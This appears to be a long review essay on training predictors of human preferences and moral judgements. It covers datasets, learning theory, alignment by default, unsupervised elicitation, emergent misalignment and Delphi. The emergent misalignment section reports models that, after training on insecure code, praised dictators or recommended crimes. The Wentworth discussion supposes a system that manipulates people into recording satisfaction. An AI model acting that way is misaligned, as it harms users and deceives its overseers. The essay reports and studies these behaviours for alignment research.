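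They then tested the scores on new answers to 140 of the prompts, with 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones. For each prompt, people ranked the original favourite, a version rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version rewritten to be generally clearer and more helpful. When two answers had different scores, individual judges preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, whether or not they had helped write the rubrics. The full scores matched the crowd's average ranking on 75% of pairs, and the core scores matched it on 76%.

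The crowd is easier to predict than its members because averaging removes much of what they disagree about. The test also somewhat favoured the rubrics, since one of the three answers was written to satisfy them. On the original answers, which models had written to reflect different points of view, the figures were only 61% and 58%, even though the participants had read them before writing their criteria. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Still, we would expect this gap if rubrics were better at recognising an improved answer than at predicting which side of a dispute people will favour.

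Asking people about their priorities in advance may be an easier way to get their reasons, but it can miss features that are linked to their scores. PRISM's participants rated the importance of qualities such as creativity and factual accuracy before they talked to any model. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared these ratings with the scores the same people later gave. Features the survey hadn't mentioned, such as length, formatting and the language of refusal, were linked to the scores at least as strongly as text measures of the qualities it did mention. Length seems to have mattered even though Kirk and colleagues had told the models to keep their answers to 50 words so that it wouldn't sway people.

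People who said they valued a quality favoured answers from models that other participants saw as strong on it, but not answers that scored well on a text measure of it. So they may know reasonably well what they want, and the text measures may miss what they mean by the quality. Concrete complaints were more useful than stated priorities. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in their scores. Still, information about the individual improved the prediction of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's choices together improved it by 1.11.

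### Letting people use their own words

PRISM also asked participants to describe, in two to five sentences, how an AI model should behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed all 1,500 answers. One researcher read each answer and recorded which of about fifty values it asked for or rejected.

Truthfulness was mentioned most often, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. On the slider, the average importance of factual answers was 89 out of 100. Many people evidently care about accuracy but don't think to mention it, perhaps because they take it for granted. Researchers can use an open question to find concerns they didn't anticipate, but it is a poor way to count how many people share them. The counts are also rough because coding the answers required judgement. When a second person independently coded a tenth of the answers, agreement was 0.49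 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Most of those who asked for truth used words such as "factual" or "accurate" without elaborating. Some of the others wanted every side of a question, so that they could make up their own minds. Some wanted reliable sources and expert consensus, and a smaller group mentioned science or peer review. Others wanted knowledge even if it was unpopular, and rejected political correctness. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up study, also separates stated preferences for true statements, truthfulness as a character trait, and admitting uncertainty.

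People who all agree with the statement "AI should be truthful" may still disagree about a particular answer, and asking them to rate the statement would hide that disagreement. Suppose someone asks whether a vaccine is safe. A reply that gives the medical consensus with citations suits people who trust experts, but people who want every side may find it slanted, and those who want unpopular truths may call it propaganda. In one PRISM conversation that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked, a user dismissed correct answers about COVID vaccines as propaganda.

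People also disagreed openly about human-like behaviour. Of the 229 who mentioned it, 57% wanted it, 33% didn't, and the rest were unsure. Many preferences also came with conditions, such as that the AI should never sound human unless asked to. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that binary comparisons can't capture such conditions, which seems too strong. A reward model's input includes the prompt as well as the answer, so it could learn the exception from a dataset that includes both ordinary prompts and prompts that ask for a human-sounding reply. The different meanings of truth are a harder problem, because two people can type the same question about vaccines and want different answers. Without information about who is asking, a reward model has to give each answer the same score for both people.

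### Whose answers to keep

If ten people judge a pair of answers and seven choose A, the developers can record only the majority choice, A, or record each vote and who cast it. Recording only A makes a 7–3 split look the same as a unanimous vote. Anonymous votes would show the split, but not whether the same three people also dissent on similar cases. If they do, that would suggest a settled difference in values and not just noise.

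HH-RLHF, an older dataset from the AI company Anthropic with about 169,000 comparisons, doesn't link choices to individuals. PRISM does, but only one person judged each prompt. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged, which lets researchers compare different people's responses to the same prompt. Its typical annotator also completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, which makes it easier to distinguish a person's tastes from random variation. For a fixed number of judgements, however, collecting more per prompt means covering fewer prompts.

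Recording people's age, sex and country is cheaper than recording their individual judgements, but it isn't a good substitute. In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) had a model infer short written descriptions of people's values from their individual judgements. The descriptions kept more than 70% of the predictive information in the judgements. Grouping people by these descriptions predicted their judgements far better than sorting them into the same number of demographic groups. He couldn't have found those groups in a dataset that kept only majority verdicts.

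### What the finished datasets reward

Developers can't easily tell what a dataset contains by reading a few hundred of its comparisons. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) developed a way to find out and applied it to seven datasets, including PRISM, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, LMArena and a set of Reddit votes. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems.

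Their method has three steps. First, they convert both answers in a pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtract one list from the other. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each input using a few features from a limited set, to summarise these differences. The set has 32 features, and a pair uses four on average. Next, a language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in plain words, such as "uses emojis". A second model applies the description to other pairs, and the researchers keep the description only if the results match the feature. Finally, they estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

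The first two steps show which preferences the dataset could measure, without using the votes. Only the last step shows which preferences people expressed. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instruction to talk about their values, but the model answers in PRISM differ mainly in tone and in whether they engage with the question. In Community Alignment, where a single model wrote deliberately diverse answers, they differ more in substance, such as whether they recommend a luxury holiday or a cheap one.

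To see how much the features leave out, the researchers used them to predict the votes. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the features averaged 0.672 and an ordinary reward model averaged 0.766. The readable features capture about two thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing. The remaining third may include subtler things that people care about, or quirks that nobody would endorse. The researchers also compared the features with the reasons some Community Alignment annotators had written down. In 60% of cases, at least one of the pair's active features matched the written reason, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

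Some results differ sharply between datasets. Reddit users favour jokes and informal language, while the annotators of PRISM and HH-RLHF mark them down. The setting probably explains more of this difference than the people do, since someone browsing Reddit may be there partly for the jokes. On LMArena, refusing a request lowers an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect among the features found there. In HH-RLHF, going along with violent or illegal requests lowers it by 14 points. Developers commonly pool the two datasets, and so train models on contradictory judgements.

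A feature can also predict votes without being the reason for them. In Community Alignment, an emphasis on sustainability lowers an answer's chances by 34 points. People were apparently rejecting irrelevant answers, since the researchers read the examples and found that sustainability mostly had nothing to do with the question. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, because 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these votes could easily learn to penalise environmental advice even when someone asks for it.

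Movva and colleagues also tried to repair the LMArena data. They took up to 1,000 pairs in which one answer most clearly refused a harmful request and the other complied, and swapped the winner and the loser. A reward model trained on the original votes chose the right answer to 8.9% of the safety questions in a standard test, where guessing would get 25%. A model trained after the swap got 46.2%, and its other scores were barely different. Most developers would want that result, but for the swapped pairs the dataset now records the researchers' judgement instead of the voters'.

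## Learning a broader task first, then specialising

A model that started from nothing would learn the accidents in a preference dataset, such as the votes against sustainability, along with everything else. Supporters of the proposal expect broad training to help. Their argument has four steps, each with a condition that could fail:

1. **Need.** No system can predict human writing well without a concept of harm. This holds only if there is no cheaper way to predict equally well, such as remembering which words usually follow "dentist".
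2. **Learning.** Training a system to predict writing therefore gives it the concept. The training has to go far enough, since a system can improve for a long time just by learning spelling and grammar.
3. **Access.** The concept ends up somewhere simple in the network, such as a single direction. The network has to use the concept as a unit, and not merely contain pieces from which someone could work it out.
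4. **Selection.** A few labelled examples pick out the concept. The labels have to fit it better than they fit anything else that is equally easy to reach.

Few people doubt that an excellent predictor of human writing would need to know what hurts people. Most of the dispute is about whether developers can access that knowledge and select it from everything else the model has learned.

### How many labels selection takes

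Learning theory gives a rough idea of what broad training saves. Suppose we have a list H of candidate concepts, one of which matches all the judges' labels. We draw cases at random, ask the judges to label them, and keep any candidate that agrees with every label. This many labels will be enough:

m = (ln|H| + ln(1/d)) / e

Here |H| is the number of candidates, e is the error rate we will tolerate on new cases, and d is the probability we will accept of choosing a candidate whose error rate is higher than e.

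A candidate that is wrong in more than a fraction e of cases has a chance below 1 − e of matching one random label, and below (1 − e)^m of matching m of them, which is less than exp(−em). With |H| candidates, the chance that any such candidate matches all m labels is at most |H| × exp(−em). Setting this equal to d and solving for m gives the formula.

A broadly trained model might have 10,000 concepts that could plausibly fit. If e and d are both 0.05, ln(10,000) is about 9.2 and ln(20) is about 3.0, so we need 12.2 divided by 0.05, or about 244 labels. One person could produce those in an afternoon. Without broad training, the candidates might be all 2^10,000 ways of setting 10,000 yes-or-no switches. The logarithm of that number is about 6,931, so we need about 139,000 labels.

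These figures assume that the judges never make mistakes. If they do, there may be no candidate that agrees with every label, and we have to look for the one that agrees most often. By the usual formula, estimating each of 10,000 candidates' rate of agreement with the judges to within five percentage points takes about 2,600 labels, which is still manageable.

A reviewer of Wentworth's essay *Alignment By Default* (2020) made the same argument in more general terms. Suppose an AI receives a constant stream of observations to predict but only an occasional label. If the labelling rule is complicated, the AI needs many labels to learn it from scratch. But the rule may be short to describe once the AI understands the process that produces the observations, and then a few labels are enough. The reviewer was confident that someone could make this argument rigorous, but didn't do so in the review.

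*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) develops a related theory that treats the pretrained model as a prior, meaning the probabilities a learner assigns to the candidate concepts before it sees any labels. We can then replace ln|H| in the formula above with ln(1/p), where p is the prior probability of the right concept. Learning a concept with a prior of 1 in 10,000 takes the same 244 labels however many other candidates there are. The paper argues that pretrained models are the best priors available in practice, because they have learned from the largest available sample. That sample is mostly things people have written, so we should expect the prior to favour concepts that people write about.

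The formula guarantees only that the chosen concept will usually agree with the labels on new cases drawn in the same way as the old ones, whatever the labels measure. If the judges prefer answers that sound confident, training on 244 labels may well select confidence as the concept. Broad training also reduces the number of labels needed to make this mistake, because the model has already learned to recognise confident writing.

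### Alignment by default

In his essay, Wentworth considered whether ordinary deep learning might produce an AI aligned with human values without a special method. He thought this was plausible but unlikely, with a probability of about 10%.

Wentworth starts by imagining a computer that simulates every molecule in a village. It could predict everything the villagers did, so it would contain their values in the same sense that their bodies do. But we couldn't tell another machine to pursue those values until we knew which patterns of molecules they corresponded to. He concludes that predictive power isn't enough to define human values, and that the hard part is finding them inside the model. In a separate exchange he added that supervised learning can't solve this problem even in principle, because it also rewards prediction.

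Real networks don't simulate molecules. Wentworth points out that networks trained only to predict often have a neuron or a direction that responds to trees, although nobody built one in. His explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, meaning a summary of the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it. The fact that a tree is an oak might matter to someone across the field, but the exact position of each of its cells doesn't. A system with limited computing power can't track every cell, so it uses the summary. Wentworth gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple representation of human values in the same way.

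He later said that almost everybody he talked to had missed the distinction between human values and their inputs. He was confident that the inputs are natural abstractions, since people care about trees, cars and other people and not about random collections of atoms. He was much less confident about the values themselves, because they vary more between cultures than the concept of a tree does. The essay's wording makes the distinction easy to miss, since it gives the 70% figure for "human values". The distinction weakens the argument but doesn't destroy it. If a network has simple representations of pain, promises and children but none of harm, it has to learn from the labels how to combine them into a concept of harm. That takes more labels than picking out a concept it already has, but far fewer than starting from raw text.

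Wentworth's account of selection is more surprising, because it relies on the labels being bad. Any procedure for collecting judgements measures something slightly different from what people value. He hopes the data will be too noisy for the system to learn the difference. The system would already have a simple representation of human values that fits the labels fairly well, so it would use that instead of learning the quirks of the procedure.

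Suppose that labels based on the judges' approval differ from labels based on the users' welfare in 2% of cases. A random sample of 30 cases has a 55% chance of including none of these. Both concepts then fit the data, and the system may learn whichever is simpler for it. With 300 cases the chance falls to about 0.2%, and a system that fits its data closely will shift towards approval. Random errors by the judges would help to hide the difference for longer. On this account, collecting more judgements from the same judges can make the result worse.

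Wentworth admitted that the labels must be good enough for a system to learn human values from them, but bad enough that it can't learn how people produced them, and that it may be impossible to meet both conditions. He expected most training objectives to be so far from human values that even a little data would reveal the difference. But developers try many objectives and keep the ones that seem to work, so he gave this selection a 10% to 20% chance of succeeding if the simple representation exists. Multiplying by the 70% chance that it exists gives 7% to 14%, consistent with his overall estimate of 10%. He thought the most likely failure was that this trial and error would favour systems that look as if they are doing what people want.

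The reviewer thought even this too optimistic. Broad training reduces the number of labels needed, but we still need some, along with an account of how they relate to values. A network might also have an equally simple representation of the wrong thing, such as goals that an organisation ends up serving even though none of its members holds them.

A reader objected that Wentworth's argument about prediction would also rule out specialising in cases where it works. A network that has learned to recognise other animals can learn to recognise koalas from a few labelled photographs, and values might be harder than koalas only in degree. Wentworth agreed that the difference was one of degree, but pointed out that the "koala" labels come from a person looking at photographs. A system with enough computing power could predict the labels better by modelling that person, including the times he mistakes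 a wombat for a koala. This hardly matters for koalas, but a system learning values this way could get people to record that they are satisfied, whether or not they are.

The reader answered that engineers needn't build a system that discards its simpler concepts. They could ask for more labels where its concepts give different answers, or have the system act only in ways consistent with all its concepts. That seems sensible for wombats, since engineers can ask a zoologist. More labels help less if they come from the same judges and contain the same mistakes.

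### Looking for the concept inside a network

Schramowski and colleagues reported in 2021 that BERT, an early language model from Google, had a "moral dimension", a direction related to right and wrong. In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (2023), Freire, Tan and Emmons looked for a direction for pleasantness in more capable models. They used pairs of scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, such as buying a toothbrush with soft bristles and buying one that hurts your gums.

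Their best result came from the differences between paired scenarios. They put each scenario into a template, such as "How pleasant is the following scenario?", and recorded the numbers the network produced. For each pair, they subtracted one scenario's list of numbers from the other's. When a template held both scenarios, they instead subtracted the list produced with the scenarios in reverse order. Then they used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these differences varied most. They used labels only to decide which end of that direction meant "more pleasant".

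This direction alone, in an OpenAI text model, gave the right answer for 73.7% of test pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. A version of BERT trained on the whole labelled training set got 74.6%. This is good evidence of access, at least for pleasantness, because the labels were used for little more than deciding which end of the direction meant more pleasant.

However, this result depended partly on the choice of pairs. The two toothbrushes differ in little except how they feel, so pleasantness was unsurprisingly the largest difference the technique found. In a collection of ordinary chatbot answers, the largest difference might be length. Freire and colleagues count the choice of data as a weak form of supervision. They also found that larger models in the same family were sometimes worse, and a prompt that helped one model could hurt another. We can't assume that every network that predicts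 text well stores pleasantness where it is equally easy to find.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, studied how much selection depends on what the model starts with. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated how moral each action was and how similar the actions were, and the researchers also obtained similarity scores from a range of language models.

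A simple learning program then used the similarity scores from one language model at a time. On each of 1,000 turns it chose one of ten actions and received a reward based on the human ratings. It learned from 25 of the actions, then chose among the other 25 without feedback. When the similarity scores were closer to people's, the program made fewer immoral choices while learning and better choices afterwards. Other ratings, such as those for honesty and fairness, gave similar results.

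A program that has learned not to steal sweets will avoid stealing a bicycle only if it treats the two thefts as similar. When researchers corrupted the similarity scores badly enough in simulations, the program did worse than one that used no similarity scores.

A control experiment counts against the possibility that the language models with human-like similarities were just better models that would have helped with anything. When the reward was the number of characters in the description, human-like similarities were no longer the best basis for learning. They also gave no significant help in predicting how difficult people would find new actions, possibly because difficulty depends on the person. Wynn and colleagues add that many modern models don't learn human-like representations on their own. Their experiment therefore supports selection for models that pass the test of access, but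 it doesn't show how many models pass.

### Training a reward model without human labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tried to do without the labels in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a project led from Anthropic. They reasoned that if a model already has the concept of a helpful and harmless answer, it should be able to label the data itself.

Their method searches for the set of labels with the highest value of

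U = α × P − I

where P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, I counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two. "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" would be a contradiction if both were true. The search usually starts with eight random labels. It then labels one case at a time, sometimes returning to an earlier case, and mostly keeps the changes that raise U. At the end, the researchers train the model on the labels it has produced.

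The paper illustrates the idea with four statements: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. There are four ways to label these true or false without contradiction. A model with a concept of harmlessness will group honesty with correct code, which leaves two labellings, one where both are the more harmless option and one where neither is. The model assigns the first a higher probability because it has learned what "harmless" means.

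The table shows the accuracy of Meta's open Llama models after training on different labels. The supplied labels are the correct answers, except in the comparison of chatbot answers, where they are individual crowdworkers' choices. The last column shows the results of an older method that searches for a direction using logical consistency alone.

| Task | Model's own labels | Supplied labels | Consistency alone |
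|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Guessing which of two bloggers is male | 79.7% | 80.5% | – |

The third row is closest to human values. Judged against the majority vote of four people, the model's labels did slightly better than the crowdworkers'. The older method barely beat guessing with the same kind of model, so a method may fail to find a concept that the model has. Wen and colleagues also trained models on labels that were equally accurate but had random errors, and those models did worse. This suggests that the model's labels follow a concept it already has, even where that concept is wrong.

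They then applied a version of the method to Claude 4 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models at the time. The pretrained model labelled 5,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained a reward model on those labels and used its scores to train an assistant. On average this assistant did as well as one trained with Anthropic's own human labels, though it was better at chat and safety and worse at maths and coding. Another of Anthropic's reward models scored the two assistants, so the test shows mainly that they came equally close to what the company already rewards.

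This strongly supports learning and access. The model received no labels, but it was given a sentence saying that output A was "more helpful, harmless, and honest" than output B. Those words selected the concept, so we should think of them as the pointer. In a blog post about the method, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, the researchers accept that people still have to supply something like a task description or a set of principles, because the method gives them limited control over the result.

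They also tried to defeat it by imagining someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asking the model which of two poems was better. It did no better than chance, since nothing in the question hinted at this preference. The model might well have learned the rule from a few dozen labels, because it can certainly recognise the word "sun". If so, people need to provide labels mostly for the parts of their values that a well-read stranger wouldn't guess.

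Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tried the same method on moral judgements. It raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 67% to 96% on the questions about everyday right and wrong in the ETHICS dataset. However, ETHICS excludes cases on which people disagreed. It has also been public since 2020, so some of it may have been in the models' training data.

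The results for utilitarian comparisons were much worse. Mistral-7B went from 49% to 60%, and a small Llama model from 52% to 60%. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that weighing consequences for different people is inherently hard. This explanation is doubtful, because the task is only to pick the more pleasant of two everyday scenes. In one pair, a little brother either giggles through a game of hide and seek or gets tired enough from it to nap without whining. Freire and colleagues also reached 73.7% on this part of ETHICS with a single direction, although they used a different model and method. The concept seems to be present in some networks, but developers who tried only one method on one model could easily miss it.

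### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on narrow examples could change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. They trained a well-behaved model on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when people asked about other things. It gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect, known as emergent misalignment, largely disappeared when the same code came with the explanation that it was for a security course.

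One explanation is that the model treats its training examples as evidence about who wrote them. Someone who secretly adds security holes to other people's software is probably unpleasant in other ways too, while someone who adds them to teach a class probably is not. If so, the examples selected a broad trait that the model already had. Supporters of the proposal are counting on this process, although here it selected the wrong trait. The alternative is that the training happened to change parts of the network that also affect other behaviour.

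OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training and found features that represent badly behaved characters. A "toxic persona" feature controlled the effect most strongly. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features in misaligned models brought them almost back to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that matched these features and found stories about villains and domination. This fits the idea that models learn the trait from broad training, but proving it would require training a model without those stories.

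Nadaf looked for the trait in an ordinary model, before any training on bad examples. He gave the model the same answers twice, once after describing the speaker as reckless and once after describing the speaker as careful. The difference in the network's activity between the two readings was similar across four unrelated subjects. Removing this difference throughout training on bad examples reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding the difference to the original model's activity produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

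He also found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects strengthened the broad effect. This makes sense if the examples are selecting a concept. A thousand pieces of bad medical advice fit "bad at medicine" as well as they fit "bad", but a mixture of bad medicine, finance, sport and code fits "bad" better. Developers who want examples to select a broad concept should probably vary the subjects.

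Removing the trait also stopped Nadaf's model from learning the narrow behaviour, so it may have blocked more than the broad effect. His model had already been trained as an assistant, and he can't say whether the trait came from that training or from reading text. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) partly fills this gap by showing that a model's activity before assistant training can be used to predict how it will answer particular questions after bad training. But in Nadaf's runs, the code for the security course led to misaligned answers at least as often as the unexplained code did, so his results didn't reproduce the difference that made the original finding so interesting.

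*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is real but fragile. In its experiments, a few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but most of this recovery depended on the length of the answers in the training data. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go back and forth between good and bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues had reported that a few hundred harmless examples restored alignment, and it would be worth checking whether answer length explains any of their result.

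Even if the effect were perfectly reliable, the trait it involves would still be crude. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) describes a theory on which broad training teaches a model to imitate many characters and later training picks one of them, but notes that the theory doesn't predict how coherent that character will be. Villains are easy to pick out because they are common and obvious in stories. The ability to tell a villain from a decent person isn't enough to decide whether the grocery assistant should buy the cigarettes. These experiments also concern how a model behaves, whereas a judgement predictor could recognise villainy perfectly without behaving well or badly.

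### How far the lesson carries

Taylor's opponent calls all this the core lesson of unsupervised learning, and asks why values should be harder to point at than more complicated tasks. The experiments support him best on concepts that writers use constantly and readers mostly agree about, such as helpfulness, ordinary wrongdoing and villainy. The support is weaker for close comparisons, like the two games of hide and seek. Broad training may give a model the concepts it needs to learn individual tastes, but somebody still has to provide labels for them.

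His version of the lesson requires that the broad task necessarily include the target. Predicting what people write necessarily includes predicting what they say about their values. It probably also includes a good deal about what they want, but only as far as that affects what they write.

The experiments on moral concepts can't settle the matter, because they all count a model as right when it agrees with human verdicts. In the blogger task, the researchers could check guesses against the gender each blogger had reported. Their annotators guessed correctly only 60% of the time, while the model reached 80% without any labels. Prompting the model with the annotators' guesses failed to bring out this ability. So a model can have a more accurate concept than its judges, and their labels can fail to make the model use it. The researchers could detect this because they had the bloggers' reports,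 but nobody has a comparable record of which chatbot answers harmed people.

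## Training the predictor and measuring how well it predicts

Even without a record of harm, developers can test a predictor on verdicts left out of its training data. This measures only how well the model predicts the judges' verdicts, and the results are easy to misread because people disagree with one another and sometimes contradict themselves.

### Fitting scores to judgements

The last layer of a language model turns a list of numbers into probabilities for the next word. To make a judgement predictor, engineers usually replace that layer with a smaller one that multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results into a single score. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from a project led by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes the usual procedure. The model reads a prompt with one of two answers, and the engineers take the score at the end of the text. They repeat this with the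 other answer and put both scores into the Bradley-Terry formula.

The training penalty, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's actual choice. If A scores one point more than B, the model gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. The loss is then 0.31 if the judge chose A and 1.31 if the judge chose B. If A scores five points more and the judge chose B, the loss is about 5. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss, which discourages large score gaps on the kinds of cases where judges often disagree.

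### What to hold out

Engineers test the model on judgements they kept out of its training, and their choice of judgements determines what the test measures. Suppose our chatbot company has verdicts from 200 people on conversations about health, money and relationships.

Researchers could hold out some of the conversations to test whether the model can handle new cases from judges and on topics it saw in training. All the comparisons for a given prompt should go on the same side of the split, or the model may do well by remembering the prompt.

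A random split of the comparisons puts the same judges and topics in both the training and test sets, so it doesn't test how well the model predicts for new judges or new topics. To test new judges, the split could hold out 40 of the 200. If accuracy drops on those 40, the model has learned the tastes of the other 160 and not those of people in general. To test new topics, the model could train on health and money and be tested on relationships. This test matters most for the proposal, since users will ask about things that nobody thought to include.

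WorldPM tested how well a predictor handles new topics, using votes on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, as the judgements to learn from. A model trained on votes from all the sites predicted 62.8% of votes on LMArena, and one trained only on votes from the mathematics site predicted 62.9%. The mathematics votes evidently taught the model something about what makes an answer good that also applies to general conversation, though this may only be a preference for complete answers.

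### The ceiling that disagreement sets

Suppose that two randomly chosen judges agree on 73% of comparisons. OpenAI's labellers agreed about that often in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Suppose also that every comparison splits people in the same proportion, with a share p choosing the more popular answer. Two judges agree when both choose that answer or both choose the other one, so

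p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

and p is about 0.84. A predictor that doesn't know who is judging can do no better than name the popular answer every time. It would then be right about 84% of the time against one judge.

If the split varies between comparisons, the ceiling on accuracy is lower. Judges who are unanimous on 46% of comparisons and evenly divided on the rest also agree 73% of the time, but the best possible predictor matches a judge's answer only 73% of the time. Developers need several judgements per comparison to find out where between 73% and 84% their ceiling lies.

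The ceiling disappears if the test uses a large panel's majority verdict. If every case splits 84 to 16, a predictor that always names the popular answer scores 84% against individual votes and 100% against majority verdicts.

Agreement varies with the judges and the cases. LMArena's founders had experts re-judge a sample of comparisons that visitors to the site had already judged. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that experts agreed with visitors 72% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time.

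People also change their own answers. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeatedly asked participants which of two patients should receive a kidney. On controversial cases, people changed their answers 10% to 18% of the time. Applying the formula above to one person asked twice gives a ceiling of 90% to 95%. If people were equally consistent about chatbot answers, a predictor that knew who was judging could beat 84% but couldn't reach 100%.

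### Delphi

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, was the best-known early attempt to predict moral judgements in general. It takes a description of a situation and replies with a short verdict, such as "it's rude". *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) built Delphi's training set, the Commonsense Norm Bank, by combining existing collections of crowdworkers' judgements, including part of ETHICS. About 1.5 million of the 1.7 million judgements came from one collection, Social Chemistry.

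*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the fuller journal account, reports that Delphi's verdicts on held-out cases matched the crowdworkers' 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. Some of this gap is probably due to the format being unfamiliar to GPT-4, since the older GPT-3 improved from 60.2% to 82.8% when its prompt included examples.

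Delphi reached 86.9% with 0.1% of the training data, fewer than 2,000 judgements. Training on the rest added about six points. This fits the claim that a broadly trained model needs few labels, at least for judgements on which most people agree.

The held-out cases came from the same collections as the training data, so the researchers also wrote 259 new situations by adding details to simple ones. Delphi classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. In these tests, the added details always moved Delphi's verdict in the same direction as people's, and the size of the change also matched in 74.5% of cases.

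Visitors to Delphi's public demo soon found cases where it did worse. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi labelled spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million okay, and $15 billion wasteful. Visitors also got racist and pro-genocide verdicts, and within days the website had a disclaimer. A predictor can have high average accuracy and still make absurd mistakes on questions that the judges would never have thought to ask.

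Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for bias by combining 213 groups of people with 38 human rights, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted any output that disagreed with a statement as an error. The error rate was 1.3% overall and about 6% for statements involving social class. When they changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the original errors may therefore have been accurate predictions about how the world treats poor people.

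Delphi's annotators were mainly educated, white Americans. Delphi predicted that eating with the left hand in India is normal, though many people there consider it unclean. *Does Moral Code have a Moral Code?* (2022) gave Delphi standard questionnaires about morality and found that its answers tended to match the principles associated with its annotators' demographic groups. We should expect this from a model that successfully predicts those annotators' judgements.

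*On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) argues that a system trained to predict moral judgements is "unsafe at any accuracy". At best, they say, it reproduces a poll of the people who supplied its data, taken at that time. Averaging a crowd's guesses of an ox's weight works because the ox has a weight, but they don't think morality is a fact of the same kind. In parts of Europe, most people hold prejudices against Roma, and a perfect predictor of their judgements would reproduce those prejudices. Talat and colleagues also argue that any system that gives moral verdicts ends up prescribing them, whatever its makers intended. People who object to a verdict can't debate it with the system as they could with one another.

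This is a strong objection to treating 92.8% as a score for moral competence, but a weaker one to using Delphi to measure what a particular group thinks. Jiang and colleagues concede much of it. They don't endorse the judgements in their data, and they want to combine prediction with principles that can correct it. They cite the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to derive moral principles from people's judgements of cases, and later argued that principles must sometimes overrule those judgements. As a first step, the researchers collected more judgements on topics that Delphi had got wrong, which reduced its disagreements about human rights from 1.3% to 0.7%. Crowdworkers still made the new judgements, but the researchers decided which of Delphi's answers counted as mistakes.

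### What improves with more data

Delphi's accuracy rose steadily with more data, but Wang and colleagues found that this isn't true of every kind of judgement. They trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on up to 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers, and tracked the models' loss on other tests.

With more data, all the models got better at spotting planted faults, such as a factual error or an answer to a different question. On questions with a correct answer, mostly in mathematics, science and coding, the 72-billion-parameter model improved throughout, while the smallest didn't improve on any test. No model got better at predicting matters of taste, as measured by LMArena votes, expert ratings and GPT-4's verdicts on helpfulness.

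Length explains part of this. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of held-out Stack Exchange pairs where voters had chosen the longer answer, but only 57% of those where they had chosen the shorter one. Accuracy then rose slowly on the pairs where the shorter answer won and barely changed on the others, so the model was relying less on length. This lowered its scores on tests where judges like long answers. When the researchers adjusted for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on most tests of taste, but more training data still didn't help.

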